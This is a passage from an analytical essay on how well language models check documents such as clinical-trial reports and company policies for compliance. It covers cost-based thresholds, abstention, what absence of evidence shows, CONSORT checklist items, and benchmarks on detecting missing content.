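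Elkan warns that the costs must be measured from a common baseline. A flag takes up a reviewer's time even when it is correct. If a review costs 1 and an undetected fault costs 10, a miss costs only 9 more than a correct flag, so the formula should use 9. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. This 10% threshold means that missing the cancer is nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy, since nine of the ten biopsies would be unnecessary.

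The rule also settles a question left open by the example of the 100 requirements, in which a lower threshold found nine more faults and raised fourteen more false alarms. The change is worth making if a miss costs more than 14/9, or about 1.6, times as much as a false alarm. Here are the total costs for the same checkers, counting a false alarm as 1:

| | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 9 |
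|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 30 | 0 | 30 | 270 |
| Original checker | 18 | 7 | 25 | 169 |
| Same checker, lower threshold | 9 | 21 | 30 | 102 |
| Better discrimination | 9 | 7 | 16 | 88 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best option in the table is to flag everything, which in practice means that a person checks all 100 items. Passing a group of items is worthwhile only if fewer than 10% of them are faulty, and even the checker with better discrimination passes 72 items of which 9 (12.5%) are faulty.

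The checkers do better once their thresholds match the costs. If their scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, a 10% threshold lowers the original checker's cost to about 64, barely less than the cost of flagging everything. The better checker's cost falls to about 44, with one or two misses and about 31 false alarms. The right threshold therefore keeps a checker from being worse than no checker, but most of the saving comes from better discrimination.

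### Abstaining is not a negative verdict

"The report does not say who assigned the patients" is a negative verdict, a claim about the document that can be wrong. "I can't tell whether the report says this" is an abstention, which makes no claim about the document and leaves the decision to someone else.

Abstentions and negative verdicts also belong to different ranges of $p$, the probability of a fault. Suppose that a miss has a loss of 9, a false alarm a loss of 1, and an abstention a loss of 0.5 because a colleague has to check the item. Passing the item then has a lower expected loss than abstaining when $9p < 0.5$, or $p$ is below about 6%. Flagging it has a lower expected loss than abstaining when $1 - p < 0.5$, or $p$ is above 50%. The checker should therefore abstain when $p$ is between about 6% and 50%, and give a negative verdict when it is higher.

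This is a problem for the idea that GPT-4o passed faulty items out of caution. If a report omits who assigned the patients, a model that avoids claims without explicit evidence should abstain from calling the item either compliant or non-compliant. "Compliant" is also a definitive claim, and no sentence in the report supports it.

RCTBench had no label for abstaining, so if a model was unsure about an item and left it off its lists, the item counted as compliant. Roman and colleagues instead counted "no evidence" as non-compliant. A model that often abstains would therefore look lenient in one study and strict in the other. Some of what He and colleagues call avoiding negative claims could be abstention that their scoring counted as compliance.

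### Models that abstain without following the rule

Experiments on question answering suggest that if the costs imply a threshold of 10%, putting that threshold in the prompt may not work. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose points for a wrong answer, and varied the penalty from 0 to 100 points. On a very hard exam, the models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence was informative enough that applying a threshold to it afterwards would have avoided large losses, but the models didn't use it when deciding whether to answer.

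Moon's study, from November 2026, looks at where this goes wrong. It uses a scoring rule that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed because ordinary grading never penalises a guess. The prompt states a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above $t$. (Here "compliance" means following this rule, not meeting a reporting standard.)

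The main test covered 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four families at three stages of post-training each. Moon gave them short factual questions and stated the rule at several thresholds. On 500 of the questions, half of the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Another language model graded the replies, and Moon checked a sample of its grades by hand. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models abstained, and it includes two larger models from a supplementary test.

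| | No rule | $t$ = 50% | $t$ = 75% | $t$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 versions, without the extra line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Mean of the 12 versions, with the extra line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B (final version), without | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| OLMo 3 7B (final version), with | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B, without | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B, with | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
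| Phi-4 (14B), without | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4 (14B), with | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

The extra line changed the abstention rate far more than the threshold, which had almost no effect. Raising $t$ from 50% to 90% lowered the mean abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, even though the higher threshold is stricter. With the line, the rates for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 rose by only about three points despite having plenty of room to rise, so the limited room above a rate of 93% doesn't fully explain the threshold's small effect.

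Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at five thresholds, without the extra line. Declining to answer at 50% implies that the model's estimated chance of being right is below 50%. If the model answers the same question at 90%, its decisions are not monotone, and no fixed estimate can make them consistent with the rule. Such reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average across the 12 models, and on 40% for the worst model. Moon acknowledges that some reversals could be noise, or that the stated threshold might shift a model's estimate.

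To test whether the models ignored the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, with 0.46 and 0.31, but as the table shows, they hardly used the threshold when deciding about their own answers.

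Training helped only in part. Moon trained the final version of OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to the rule at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 17% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, but 31% at the stricter 50%. At 75% it answered 1%, and adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence undid its abstention too.

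Moon concludes that "a high abstention rate is not evidence of compliance", and recommends also reporting whether decisions change with the threshold and which questions the model answers. The results may not carry over to the strongest models. In the case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would all have scored higher by abstaining on everything. Still, a model that often uses a "no evidence" option added to a compliance prompt may not be applying the intended threshold, because the wording alone could have made it abstain more.

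It is safer to get a probability from the model and apply the threshold outside it. Moon tried this too, recalibrating the probability that each model assigned to its own answer being true on labelled questions. At a threshold of 50%, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, whereas the models given only the extra line answered 7%. But the method depended on the labelled questions resembling the new ones. When it was recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another at a threshold of 75%, it scored worse than abstaining every time. A compliance checker recalibrated on trial reports could go wrong in the same way on loan applications.

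## When silence in a document counts as a violation

When a checker finds no passage about an item, the right verdict also depends on how likely the search was to find such a passage if it existed and whether the standard requires one in this case. He et al. treated silence as a fault on several items where models answered "not applicable". The official guidance supports them on only some of these items.

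### From "not found" to "not there"

Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a statement is absent from a document after a search for it has come up empty:

$$\frac{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{not found})}{P(\text{present} \mid \text{not found})} = \frac{P(\text{not found} \mid \text{absent})}{P(\text{not found} \mid \text{present})} \times \frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{present})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the search finds nothing when the statement is absent with how often it finds nothing when the statement is there. Suppose the checker never mistakes an irrelevant sentence for the right one, and finds the right one with probability $r$ if it exists. The likelihood ratio is then $1/(1-r)$. If 30% of the required statements are missing to begin with, an empty search changes that figure as follows:

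| Chance of finding an existing statement ($r$) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the statement is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 30% |
| 50% | 2 | 46% |
| 90% | 10 | 81% |
| 99% | 100 | 98% |

The probability of a failure before the search also matters. In RCTBench, 87% of the reports fail item 10, so even if a search finds only half of the existing statements, a report in which it finds nothing has a 93% chance of failing.

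An essay on the website Read the Sequences explains why an empty search is evidence of an omission. The probability of an omission before the search is a weighted average of its probabilities after a successful search and after an empty one. If finding the item would make an omission less likely, not finding it must make an omission more likely, though perhaps only by a tiny amount.

The philosopher Elliott Sober also measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, in a 2009 article that uses fossils as its main example. Few organisms fossilise, so biologists would often fail to find an intermediate form even if two species shared an ancestor. The missing fossil is therefore weak evidence against common ancestry.

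In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, Brewer objects to the view that absence counts as evidence only where one would strongly expect to find something. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have that expectation, but they still argue from what is missing. Brewer thinks they are justified because such arguments let them investigate related assumptions. A compliance reviewer could likewise treat an empty search as a reason to check whether the file lacks a page or the authors moved their methods to a supplement.

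To draw a conclusion about the trial itself, and not only about what the report contains, we also need $m$, the probability that the authors would mention an event if it had happened. If authors never comment on events that didn't happen, an empty search favours "it didn't happen" by a likelihood ratio of $1/(1-mr)$, where $r$ is the probability that the search finds an existing statement. Suppose the search finds 90% of existing statements and authors mention half of all important changes. An empty search then favours "the report mentions no change" by 10 to 1, but "the trial had no change" by only 1.8 to 1. Even a perfect search would raise the second ratio only to 2 to 1.

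For changes to a trial's outcomes (the results it sets out to measure), $m$ may be close to zero. In the official explanation of *CONSORT 2010*, Moher et al. (2010) cite two comparisons of trial protocols with the published reports. The primary outcomes differed in 62% of cases in one comparison and 40% in the other, but none of the 150 reports mentioned a change. Silence in these reports was therefore no evidence that the researchers had kept to their protocol.

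### Arguments from ignorance and closed worlds

Logicians call this kind of reasoning an argument from ignorance, and many textbooks list it as a fallacy. "Nobody has shown that this drug is dangerous, so it is safe" is a bad argument if nobody has tested the drug, but a much better one after several large trials. Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) discusses many everyday cases in which such reasoning is legitimate, along with abuses such as the Salem witchcraft trials.

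According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton considers these arguments sound when we also know that, if the thing were true, some sign of it would have come to light. His examples include negative test results in chemistry and historians' inferences from the silence of their sources. In the terms above, this extra premise means that $m$ and $r$ are both high.

Databases often rely on a similar premise. In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described the closed-world assumption, under which a fact counts as false if it doesn't follow from the database. An airline lists the flights it operates, so a customer who finds no direct flight from Oslo to Lima can conclude that the airline has none. Under an open-world assumption, the customer couldn't tell whether it had one.

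The closed-world assumption is reliable if the airline enters every flight. Reiter showed that it can fail when a database records that one of two claims is true but not which one. If the database records only that a nurse or a pharmacist assigned the patients, it doesn't follow that either one in particular did. The assumption therefore treats both claims as false, which contradicts the record.

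A checker that has carefully read all of a trial report can go from "I found no statement about interim analyses" to "there is no such statement". But the report may leave out things that happened in the trial. A model that calls item 3b "not applicable" because the article mentions no changes is extending the closed-world assumption from the text to the trial, by assuming that no changes were made. The comparisons with protocols suggest that this is unsafe.

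### A duty to report shifts the burden

A reporting rule can make this second inference unnecessary, because the verdict is then about the report rather than the trial. The calculation no longer includes $m$, the probability that an event would be mentioned, and depends only on the quality of the search.

The rule places the burden of proof on the authors, who have to supply the required statement. The checker doesn't have to show that anything went wrong. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are convincing even when we can't assume that the truth would have come to light. Burdens of proof are one way to explain such cases. A court can acquit for lack of evidence without believing that a guilty defendant would have left some, because the prosecution has to produce the evidence. In a compliance check the authors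 carry that burden, so a missing statement counts against them.

Silence is a violation only if the rule required a statement. Some rules require one from everyone, while others require one only if a particular event happened. Under the second kind, the checker again has to guess whether the event happened in the trial.

### Four hard items in CONSORT

He and colleagues give items 3b, 7b and 14b as examples where models wrongly answered "not applicable". In their view, these items require authors to state whether something occurred, so saying nothing is non-compliant even if it didn't occur. The table compares that view with the official texts and also includes item 11a, which raises the same problem.

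| Item in the 2010 edition | Wording of the 2010 checklist | Official explanation from 2010 | Change in the 2025 edition | If nothing happened and the report is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3b, changes to methods | "Important changes", with reasons | Report changes fully | Merged with changes to outcomes (item 10) | Not applicable |
| 7b, interim analyses | "When applicable" | Report whether anyone took interim looks at the data | Condition removed (item 16b) | Non-compliant under the explanation, debatable under the 2010 checklist alone |
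| 11a, blinding | "If done" | Always state who was blinded | Condition removed (item 20a) | Non-compliant under the explanation, debatable under the 2010 checklist alone |
| 14b, why the trial ended | No condition | Give the reason | "If relevant" added (item 23b) | Non-compliant in 2010, not applicable in 2025 |

The models' answer is easiest to defend on item 3b, because Moher et al. want authors to report important changes in full but don't ask them to state that there were none. They do ask for negative statements on other items, such as 8b, where authors who used no restrictions in their randomisation should say so or write that they used simple randomisation. The 2025 guidance doesn't ask authors to state that the trial had no changes either. The EQUATOR Network's *Changes to trial protocol*, an official guidance page on the new item, tells authors to report all major changes, when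 they occurred and why.

If a trial had no important changes, a report that doesn't mention any therefore breaks no rule, and "non-compliant" is too harsh. But the models' stated reason, that the article mentions no changes, is poor evidence that there were none. A checker needs the protocol or the trial's registry entry to find out. With only the report, the most defensible answer is to abstain, which RCTBench didn't allow.

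Item 7b is harder because the checklist and its explanation differ. "When applicable" in the checklist suggests that authors who carried out no interim analyses can leave the subject out. Moher et al., however, ask authors to report *whether* they or a monitoring committee looked at the accumulating data, which calls for an answer either way. The answer matters because repeated looks at the data, each using the usual 5% significance level, raise the overall rate of false positives well above 5%. A short sentence is enough to comply. One report that Moher et al. reproduce as a good example for item 3b includes the words "no interim analyses for efficacy or futility were done".

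The prompt that He and colleagues used contained the checklist but not the explanation. A model that found no interim analyses and answered "not applicable" was therefore following the checklist's wording, "when applicable". That answer would be harder to defend under the 2025 edition, because the new item has no such condition and Hopewell and colleagues again ask authors to disclose whether anyone took interim looks at the data.

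Item 11a has the same structure. The checklist item covers who was blinded "if done", but Moher et al. want authors to state who was blinded regardless of whether blinding was possible. The RCTBench prompt instructed models to mark the item "not applicable" for open-label trials, which have no blinding. That is reasonable if the report describes the trial as open-label. If the report doesn't mention blinding, the model has to guess whether there was any, and the omission is a fault under Moher et al.'s guidance.

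Trial reports often don't state whether anyone was blinded. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 622 anaesthesiology trials, 38% of which were not explicitly described as blinded or unblinded. The 2025 edition drops "if done", so a report stating that nobody was blinded would now comply with the item. RCTBench would have labelled the item "not applicable".

He and colleagues are right about item 14b in the edition they used. The 2010 checklist asks why the trial ended or stopped, and Moher et al. want a reason from every trial, even if the researchers reached their planned sample size. In 2025, Hopewell and colleagues added "if relevant" and asked for the reason when a trial stopped before its planned completion. A model that answers "not applicable" for a trial that ran its full course would be wrong under the 2010 edition but right under the 2025 one.

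But silence isn't good evidence that a trial ran its full course. Moher et al. note that only 0.1% of trials report stopping early because the treatment worked, and suspect that many others stopped early without reporting it. A checker can look for clues elsewhere in the report. If the authors planned for 500 patients and recruited 240, they should explain why. If they recruited all 500, "not applicable" becomes much more plausible under the 2025 edition.

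These disputes can't explain most of GPT-4o's misses on RCTBench. No item except 9, 10 and 14a can have more than 84 non-compliant labels, so items 3b, 6b and 7b account for at most 252 of the 847. Item 6b, on changes to outcomes, is included because it works like 3b. Even if all 252 labels were wrong and GPT-4o had missed every one, removing them would raise its estimated recall on non-compliant items from 9–18% to only 13–26%.

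### A checker that can answer "no evidence"

In a paper from August 2026, Roman and colleagues gave their models a separate label for silence. Their system, CTRAG, used 45 documents from one organisation, including security policies, legal agreements and annual reports. It split them into fixed-length pieces, retrieved the pieces that best matched each regulatory question (or "control"), and passed these to a language model, which could answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "no evidence".

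When prompted directly, without worked examples, GPT-4 never exceeded 30% recall on non-compliant items, whatever the length and number of the pieces of text. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised recall to 55%, and the researchers then counted "no evidence" as a failure.

| Model | Direct prompting, best setting | With worked examples | "No evidence" also counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
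| GPT-4 | 30% | 55% | 85.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 18% | 52.5% | 69.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 23% | 47.5% | 68.0% |

The last two columns are for pieces of 800 characters, four per question. For the last column, Roman and colleagues also merged the "no evidence" and non-compliant reference labels, so it covers a larger class of failures.

Roman and colleagues wrote the worked examples after studying the models' mistakes. In one kind of case, a vendor relied on a cloud provider that met the requirement. The human analysts accepted this as compliance, but the models didn't until an example explained the rule. Since the researchers seem to have studied and tested the models on the same controls, part of the improvement may not carry over to another company.

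The paper gives percentages rather than counts, but the percentages for GPT-4 fit 183 controls, of which 108 were compliant, 40 were non-compliant and 35 had the reference label "no evidence". It is unclear why this differs from Roman and colleagues' description of 240 controls labelled only "pass" or "fail". All the counts below are reconstructed from percentages in the same way.

In its best setting under direct prompting, GPT-4 called only 14 controls non-compliant, and 12 of those verdicts were correct. It answered "no evidence" about 74 times. GPT-4 therefore often reported that it had found nothing, but rarely concluded that the company had failed the control.

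The next table shows GPT-4's answers once it had the worked examples. Some cells are ranges because the published figures don't fix them exactly.

| Reference label | Answered "compliant" | Answered "non-compliant" | Answered "no evidence" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 83 | 0–7 | 18–25 | 108 |
| Non-compliant | 0–7 | 22 | 11–18 | 40 |
| No evidence | 4–11 | 2–9 | 22 | 35 |
| Total | 94 | 31 | 58 | 183 |

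Counting "no evidence" as a failure merges the two middle columns of negative answers into one, and the two lower rows of labels into one. GPT-4 then caught 64 of 75 failures, which is the published recall of 85.3%, and wrongly flagged 25 of the 108 compliant controls, a false-alarm rate of 23%. Of its 89 flags, 64 were correct, a precision of 71.9%.

The larger class of failures makes the rise from 55% to 85.3% hard to interpret, but the improvement isn't just due to merging the labels. GPT-4 called at most 7 of the original 40 failures compliant, so counting "no evidence" as a failure would have caught at least 33 of them, or 82.5%, even with the reference labels unchanged.

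GPT-4o did fairly well under the same rule, catching 58 of the 75 failures (77.3%) and wrongly flagging 33 of the 108 compliant controls. Without worked examples, it had missed most of the non-compliant items, as GPT-4 had. A model that seldom labels anything non-compliant can still be useful if it can report in some other way that it found nothing.

### How much a "no evidence" verdict is worth

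The counts provide a rough test of the assumption behind this rule, that a company's documents would normally mention a requirement it met. Of GPT-4's 58 "no evidence" verdicts, 33 to 40 were for controls in the larger class of failures. So 57% to 69% of these verdicts corresponded to real failures, compared with at least 77% of explicit "non-compliant" verdicts.

GPT-4 answered "no evidence" between 1.9 and 3.2 times as often for failing controls as for compliant ones. That makes the answer weak evidence of a violation, since a search that found 90% of existing passages would give a ratio of about 10. Counting the answer as a violation is still reasonable if missing a violation is at least as bad as a false alarm, because a control that gets this answer is more likely to fail than pass. But human analysts had passed at least 18 of the 58 controls for which GPT-4 reported no evidence.

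For some controls, a duty to document would better justify treating silence as a violation. The paper's sample control covers whether the company assigns roles for responding to security incidents, and its guidelines require analysts to confirm that the documents define these roles and that someone reviewed the policy in the past year. If no such document exists, the company fails this control even if every employee knows what to do. When a control requires only that the company do something, missing documentation is just evidence that the company doesn't do it, and the strength of that evidence depends on what companies usually write down.

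Both justifications assume that the information is missing from the documents. But CTRAG's model sees only the retrieved pieces, so it can't distinguish a passage that the search missed from one that doesn't exist. In one early setting, the system cut the documents into pieces of 200 characters and retrieved one per question. GPT-4 then answered "no evidence" for about three quarters of the 183 controls, although only 35 had that reference label. It called only 16% of the compliant controls compliant, so counting "no evidence" as a failure in that setting would have wrongly failed the company on the other 84%.

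Better retrieval doesn't solve the problem completely. Roman and colleagues also tried cutting the documents at logical breaks in the text, but the models then tended to report no evidence even when given the supporting passage. A "no evidence" verdict can therefore mean that the company wrote nothing relevant, that the search missed the passage or that the model overlooked it.

Roman and colleagues can't separate these causes because they estimated the search's success from the models' own answers. Checking the retrieved passages against the analysts' sources would have required manual work, so they counted each "no evidence" answer as a failed search. In the final system, they counted the same answer as a failure by the company.

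A better test is possible because the analysts noted which documents they consulted for each control. For the controls that the company passed, someone could estimate $r$ for the search by counting how often it retrieves the passage that convinced the analysts. Rerunning the model with those passages supplied would show how often it misses them.

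## Whether models hold back or fail to notice

A checker can miss an omission because it notices the gap but doesn't report it, or because it never notices the gap. To tell these cases apart, researchers can lower the checker's threshold for flagging omissions. If the checker had noticed the gaps, it should now catch many more of them with few extra false alarms, whereas if it hadn't, detections and false alarms will rise together.

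The table compares two checkers whose scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier. One has an AUC of 0.90 and the other 0.575, the highest that any of eight judges achieved in an experiment on clinical notes.

| Faults caught | False-alarm rate with an AUC of 0.90 | False-alarm rate with an AUC of 0.575 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 39% |
| 80% | 17% | 72% |

With a strict threshold, both models catch 8% of the faults and seem equally reluctant to report them. But only the first is over-calibrated in the sense that He and colleagues probably meant. For the second, a threshold low enough to catch most faults would also flag most sound documents.

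The test works only if what a model notices affects the score it gives. A model that noticed a gap and still gave the document full marks would look just like one that had noticed nothing. Researchers need other evidence to rule that out, such as the reasons the model gives for its verdict.

### Missing lines in poems and code

The simplest experiments specify exactly what a document should contain. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, June 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to software code). The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a short program could solve the task perfectly.

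The benchmark scores models by F1 on the lines they list. Fourteen models took the test, two of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 16 results. The table shows four of these, followed by two from a later rerun with a newer model.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
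| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompts | 98.6% | 100% | 44.7% | 81.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, generic prompt | 98.6% | 100% | 23.4% | 74.0% |

GPT-4o's average ranked eighth of the 16, and its score on pull requests was within a point of the best, so it was not unusually bad at finding missing lines.

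Reluctance is an unlikely cause of the low scores. The prompt for the poems ends with the question "What lines did I miss?", which implies that some are missing. A model can therefore answer by naming a line, without having to make a negative claim.

The rerun comes from *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks and tests it by having coding agents rebuild several of them. The agents tried two sets of prompts with Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The first run broke down on long prompts. The second used smaller chunks and checks that triggered reruns, and the pooled F1 with the original prompts rose from 71% to 96%. The model was then nearly perfect on poems and number sequences. The results therefore aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025, and some of the original difficulty may have come from long inputs rather than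 from having to notice what was missing.

On pull requests, Claude 4 Sonnet listed too many lines as missing rather than too few. An average pull request had 3.8 missing lines, but with the original prompts the model listed 13.1. It caught 99.9% of the missing lines, though only 29% of the lines it listed were missing. With the generic prompt, it listed 26.1 lines and caught slightly fewer of the missing ones. A model can therefore have a low F1 on this benchmark despite very high recall.

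### Why a gap might be hard to see

Fu and colleagues also ran the reverse test on three models, inserting lines from the Harry Potter books into poems and pull requests. The models found the inserted lines with an F1 of about 99.5% in poems and at least 86.2% in pull requests. They scored an average of 56.9 percentage points lower on deleted lines (the paper gives this as 56.9%, but only percentage points fit its published scores). The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem or a piece of code even to a reader who hasn't seen the original.

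Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which transformers (the design behind most current language models) relate one part of a text to another. For each token, the model computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from every token it can access. It then takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line leaves no tokens, so there is no key for a query to match.

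To test this, Fu and colleagues marked each gap with either a tag reading "missing line" or a row of underscores. Averaged over both kinds of marker, F1 rose by 35.7% relative to the starting score, or about 16 percentage points. On the two kinds of document used in both experiments, the tag closed just over a third of the difference in score between missing and inserted lines, and the underscores closed about a quarter.

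The gain is weak evidence for the attention explanation. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also reveals the number and location of the gaps, which would help whatever the cause of the failures. The missing line also still has attention keys, because it appears in the original document a few thousand tokens earlier. The model has to detect that the line has no counterpart in the copy. Fu and colleagues call this explanation an initial hypothesis, and they didn't measure attention.

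Attention can also represent some absences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature inside a model that responds to a particular pair of tokens unless the word "twitter" also appears. When it does, "twitter" draws attention away and suppresses the feature, so an active feature implies that "twitter" is absent. This mechanism works for one specific word, so it doesn't show that a model can notice an unspecified gap. But it suggests that the difficulty comes more from not knowing what to look for than from absence itself. Claude 4 Sonnet's near-perfect scores on poems are also evidence against a fixed limit, assuming that it uses the same basic mechanism.

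### Newer models and missing parts in pictures

Few results exist for the models of 2026. In June 2026, the website for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*) still listed only the original 14 models. The closest substitute is a test on images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of the subject from each of 452 pictures and asked nine recent models whether that part was visible. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, correctly answering "not visible" for 70.1% of the edited pictures, and MiMo v2.6 Pro did worst, at 39.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2%. Human annotators scored 97.6%.

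On the unedited pictures, the models were right 94.2% to 99.8% of the time. A strict threshold would produce this pattern of few false alarms and many misses. If the scores behind Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers followed bell curves, its $d'$ would be at least 2.3, which indicates good discrimination, and its criterion $c$ would be at least 1.0, which indicates a strong bias against answering "not visible".

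Reluctance explains the wrong answers less well. A model that was unsure could have answered that the part was hard to see, but the models more often answered that the missing part was clearly visible. Perhaps they relied on what such pictures usually contain. The models gave answers without confidence scores, so it is unclear how many of the misses a lower threshold for reporting a missing part would correct.

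### One fact removed from a clinical note

The most direct test of the two explanations is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026). It concerns clinical notes drafted from recorded consultations by AI "scribes", which some doctors now use. In three human audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Companies often check the notes with an LLM judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems. The paper measured whether these judges can find omissions.

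Fox and colleagues needed notes in which a particular fact was certainly missing. They examined two existing collections that pair transcripts with clinicians' notes, but the notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies with their own transcripts in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They therefore had a model extract a sheet of facts from each transcript and had other models audit it. As a check, they compared the extraction with 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations, and it had recovered 646 of them. They then used the sheet to repair the clinician's note until it covered all the important facts, and deleted one fact from the complete note to make a flawed copy.

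Deleting a fact was difficult because notes often state the same fact more than once. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. Most of the rejected attempts left the fact elsewhere in the note or made the note read unnaturally. The evaluation set contains 293 notes with one omission, 202 with one commission (an added or altered statement), and 112 complete counterparts. Of the 293 notes with an omission, 150 contain no trace of the deleted fact, 86 contain a fragment of it, and 57 still state all of it elsewhere.

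The eight judges all used the same model from the GPT family but differed in three ways. Some checked only that the transcript supported everything in the note ("faithfulness"), while others also checked whether anything important was missing ("completeness"). Some answered yes or no, while others gave a score from 0 to 10. Some judged each note once, while others judged it eight times and combined the results.

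Fox and colleagues report two measures. The first, *paired discrimination*, is how often a judge scores a flawed note below the complete version of the same note. Ties count as half, so random scoring gives 0.5. The second is how often each judge flags a note presented alone, because in practice nobody has the complete version for comparison.

| Judge | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes | AUC, omissions |
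|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.503 |
| Faithfulness, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% | 0.512 |
| Completeness too, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.542 |
| Completeness too, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.562 |
| Faithfulness, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.549 |
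| Completeness too, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 0.573 |
| Completeness too, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.575 |

The judges found commissions easily but hardly any omissions. Four of them were not told to look for omissions, but the other four did little better. Judges that detected more omissions also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they didn't notice the gaps. The two that flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission also flagged about 32% of the complete ones.

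When the completeness judge scored each note once, it gave the flawed note and its complete twin the same score in 63% of pairs. It scored the flawed note lower in 27% and higher in 10%.

The paired results give a rough estimate of the share of omissions a judge detects. If it detects a share $q$ and is at chance on the rest, its paired discrimination is $q + (1-q)/2$. The best judge's paired discrimination of 0.634 implies that it detects 27% of omissions, compared with 88% of commissions. On this estimate, almost three quarters of the omissions do not affect the judge's scores, even with the complete note for comparison, so no threshold could recover them.

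Single notes are harder still, presumably because scores vary more from one consultation to the next than between a note and its twin. The scored judges' thresholds were slightly too low. They flagged notes that scored about 7 or lower, or below 8 in the eight-vote versions, whereas the best cut-offs in hindsight were between 8.2 and 8.5. But no judge caught more than 8.3% of the omissions at any cut-off that kept false alarms to 10% or less. Fox and colleagues conclude that "what is missing is separability, not calibration", which comes close to directly rejecting the over-calibration idea for these judges.

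Some of the missed omissions may not need flagging. If a note states a fact twice and loses one mention, it arguably still records the fact, and the best judge's paired score on these cases was only 0.526. But the same judge still scored only 0.690 when the fact was missing from the note entirely.

Chen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry outside medicine when they had models review answer keys with planted errors. Net of false alarms on faultless keys, the detection rate was 0.30 for wrongly included answers and 0.09 for missing answers, and the interval around the second figure includes zero. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether or not the errors were omissions.

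### Remedies that only made judges readier to flag

The table of eight judges covers three possible remedies. Asking about completeness as well as faithfulness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.036 to 0.082, but also increased false alarms in every comparison. Replacing the yes-or-no answer with a score added 0.043 to 0.073 and made the judges flag less of everything. Voting eight times instead of once added 0.009 to 0.052. All three together raised paired discrimination from 0.500 to 0.634, but the judge was still not useful on single notes.

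A further experiment suggests that asking for completeness mostly lowers the judge's threshold for flagging a text. Fox and colleagues tested the request on MEDEC, a set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. All of these errors are wrong statements, so there are no omissions to find. Adding completeness to the prompt still raised the share of faulty texts that the judge flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of faultless texts from 52.8% to 72.9%. The AUC, which measures how well the judge separates faulty texts from faultless ones, was about 0.8 with either prompt.

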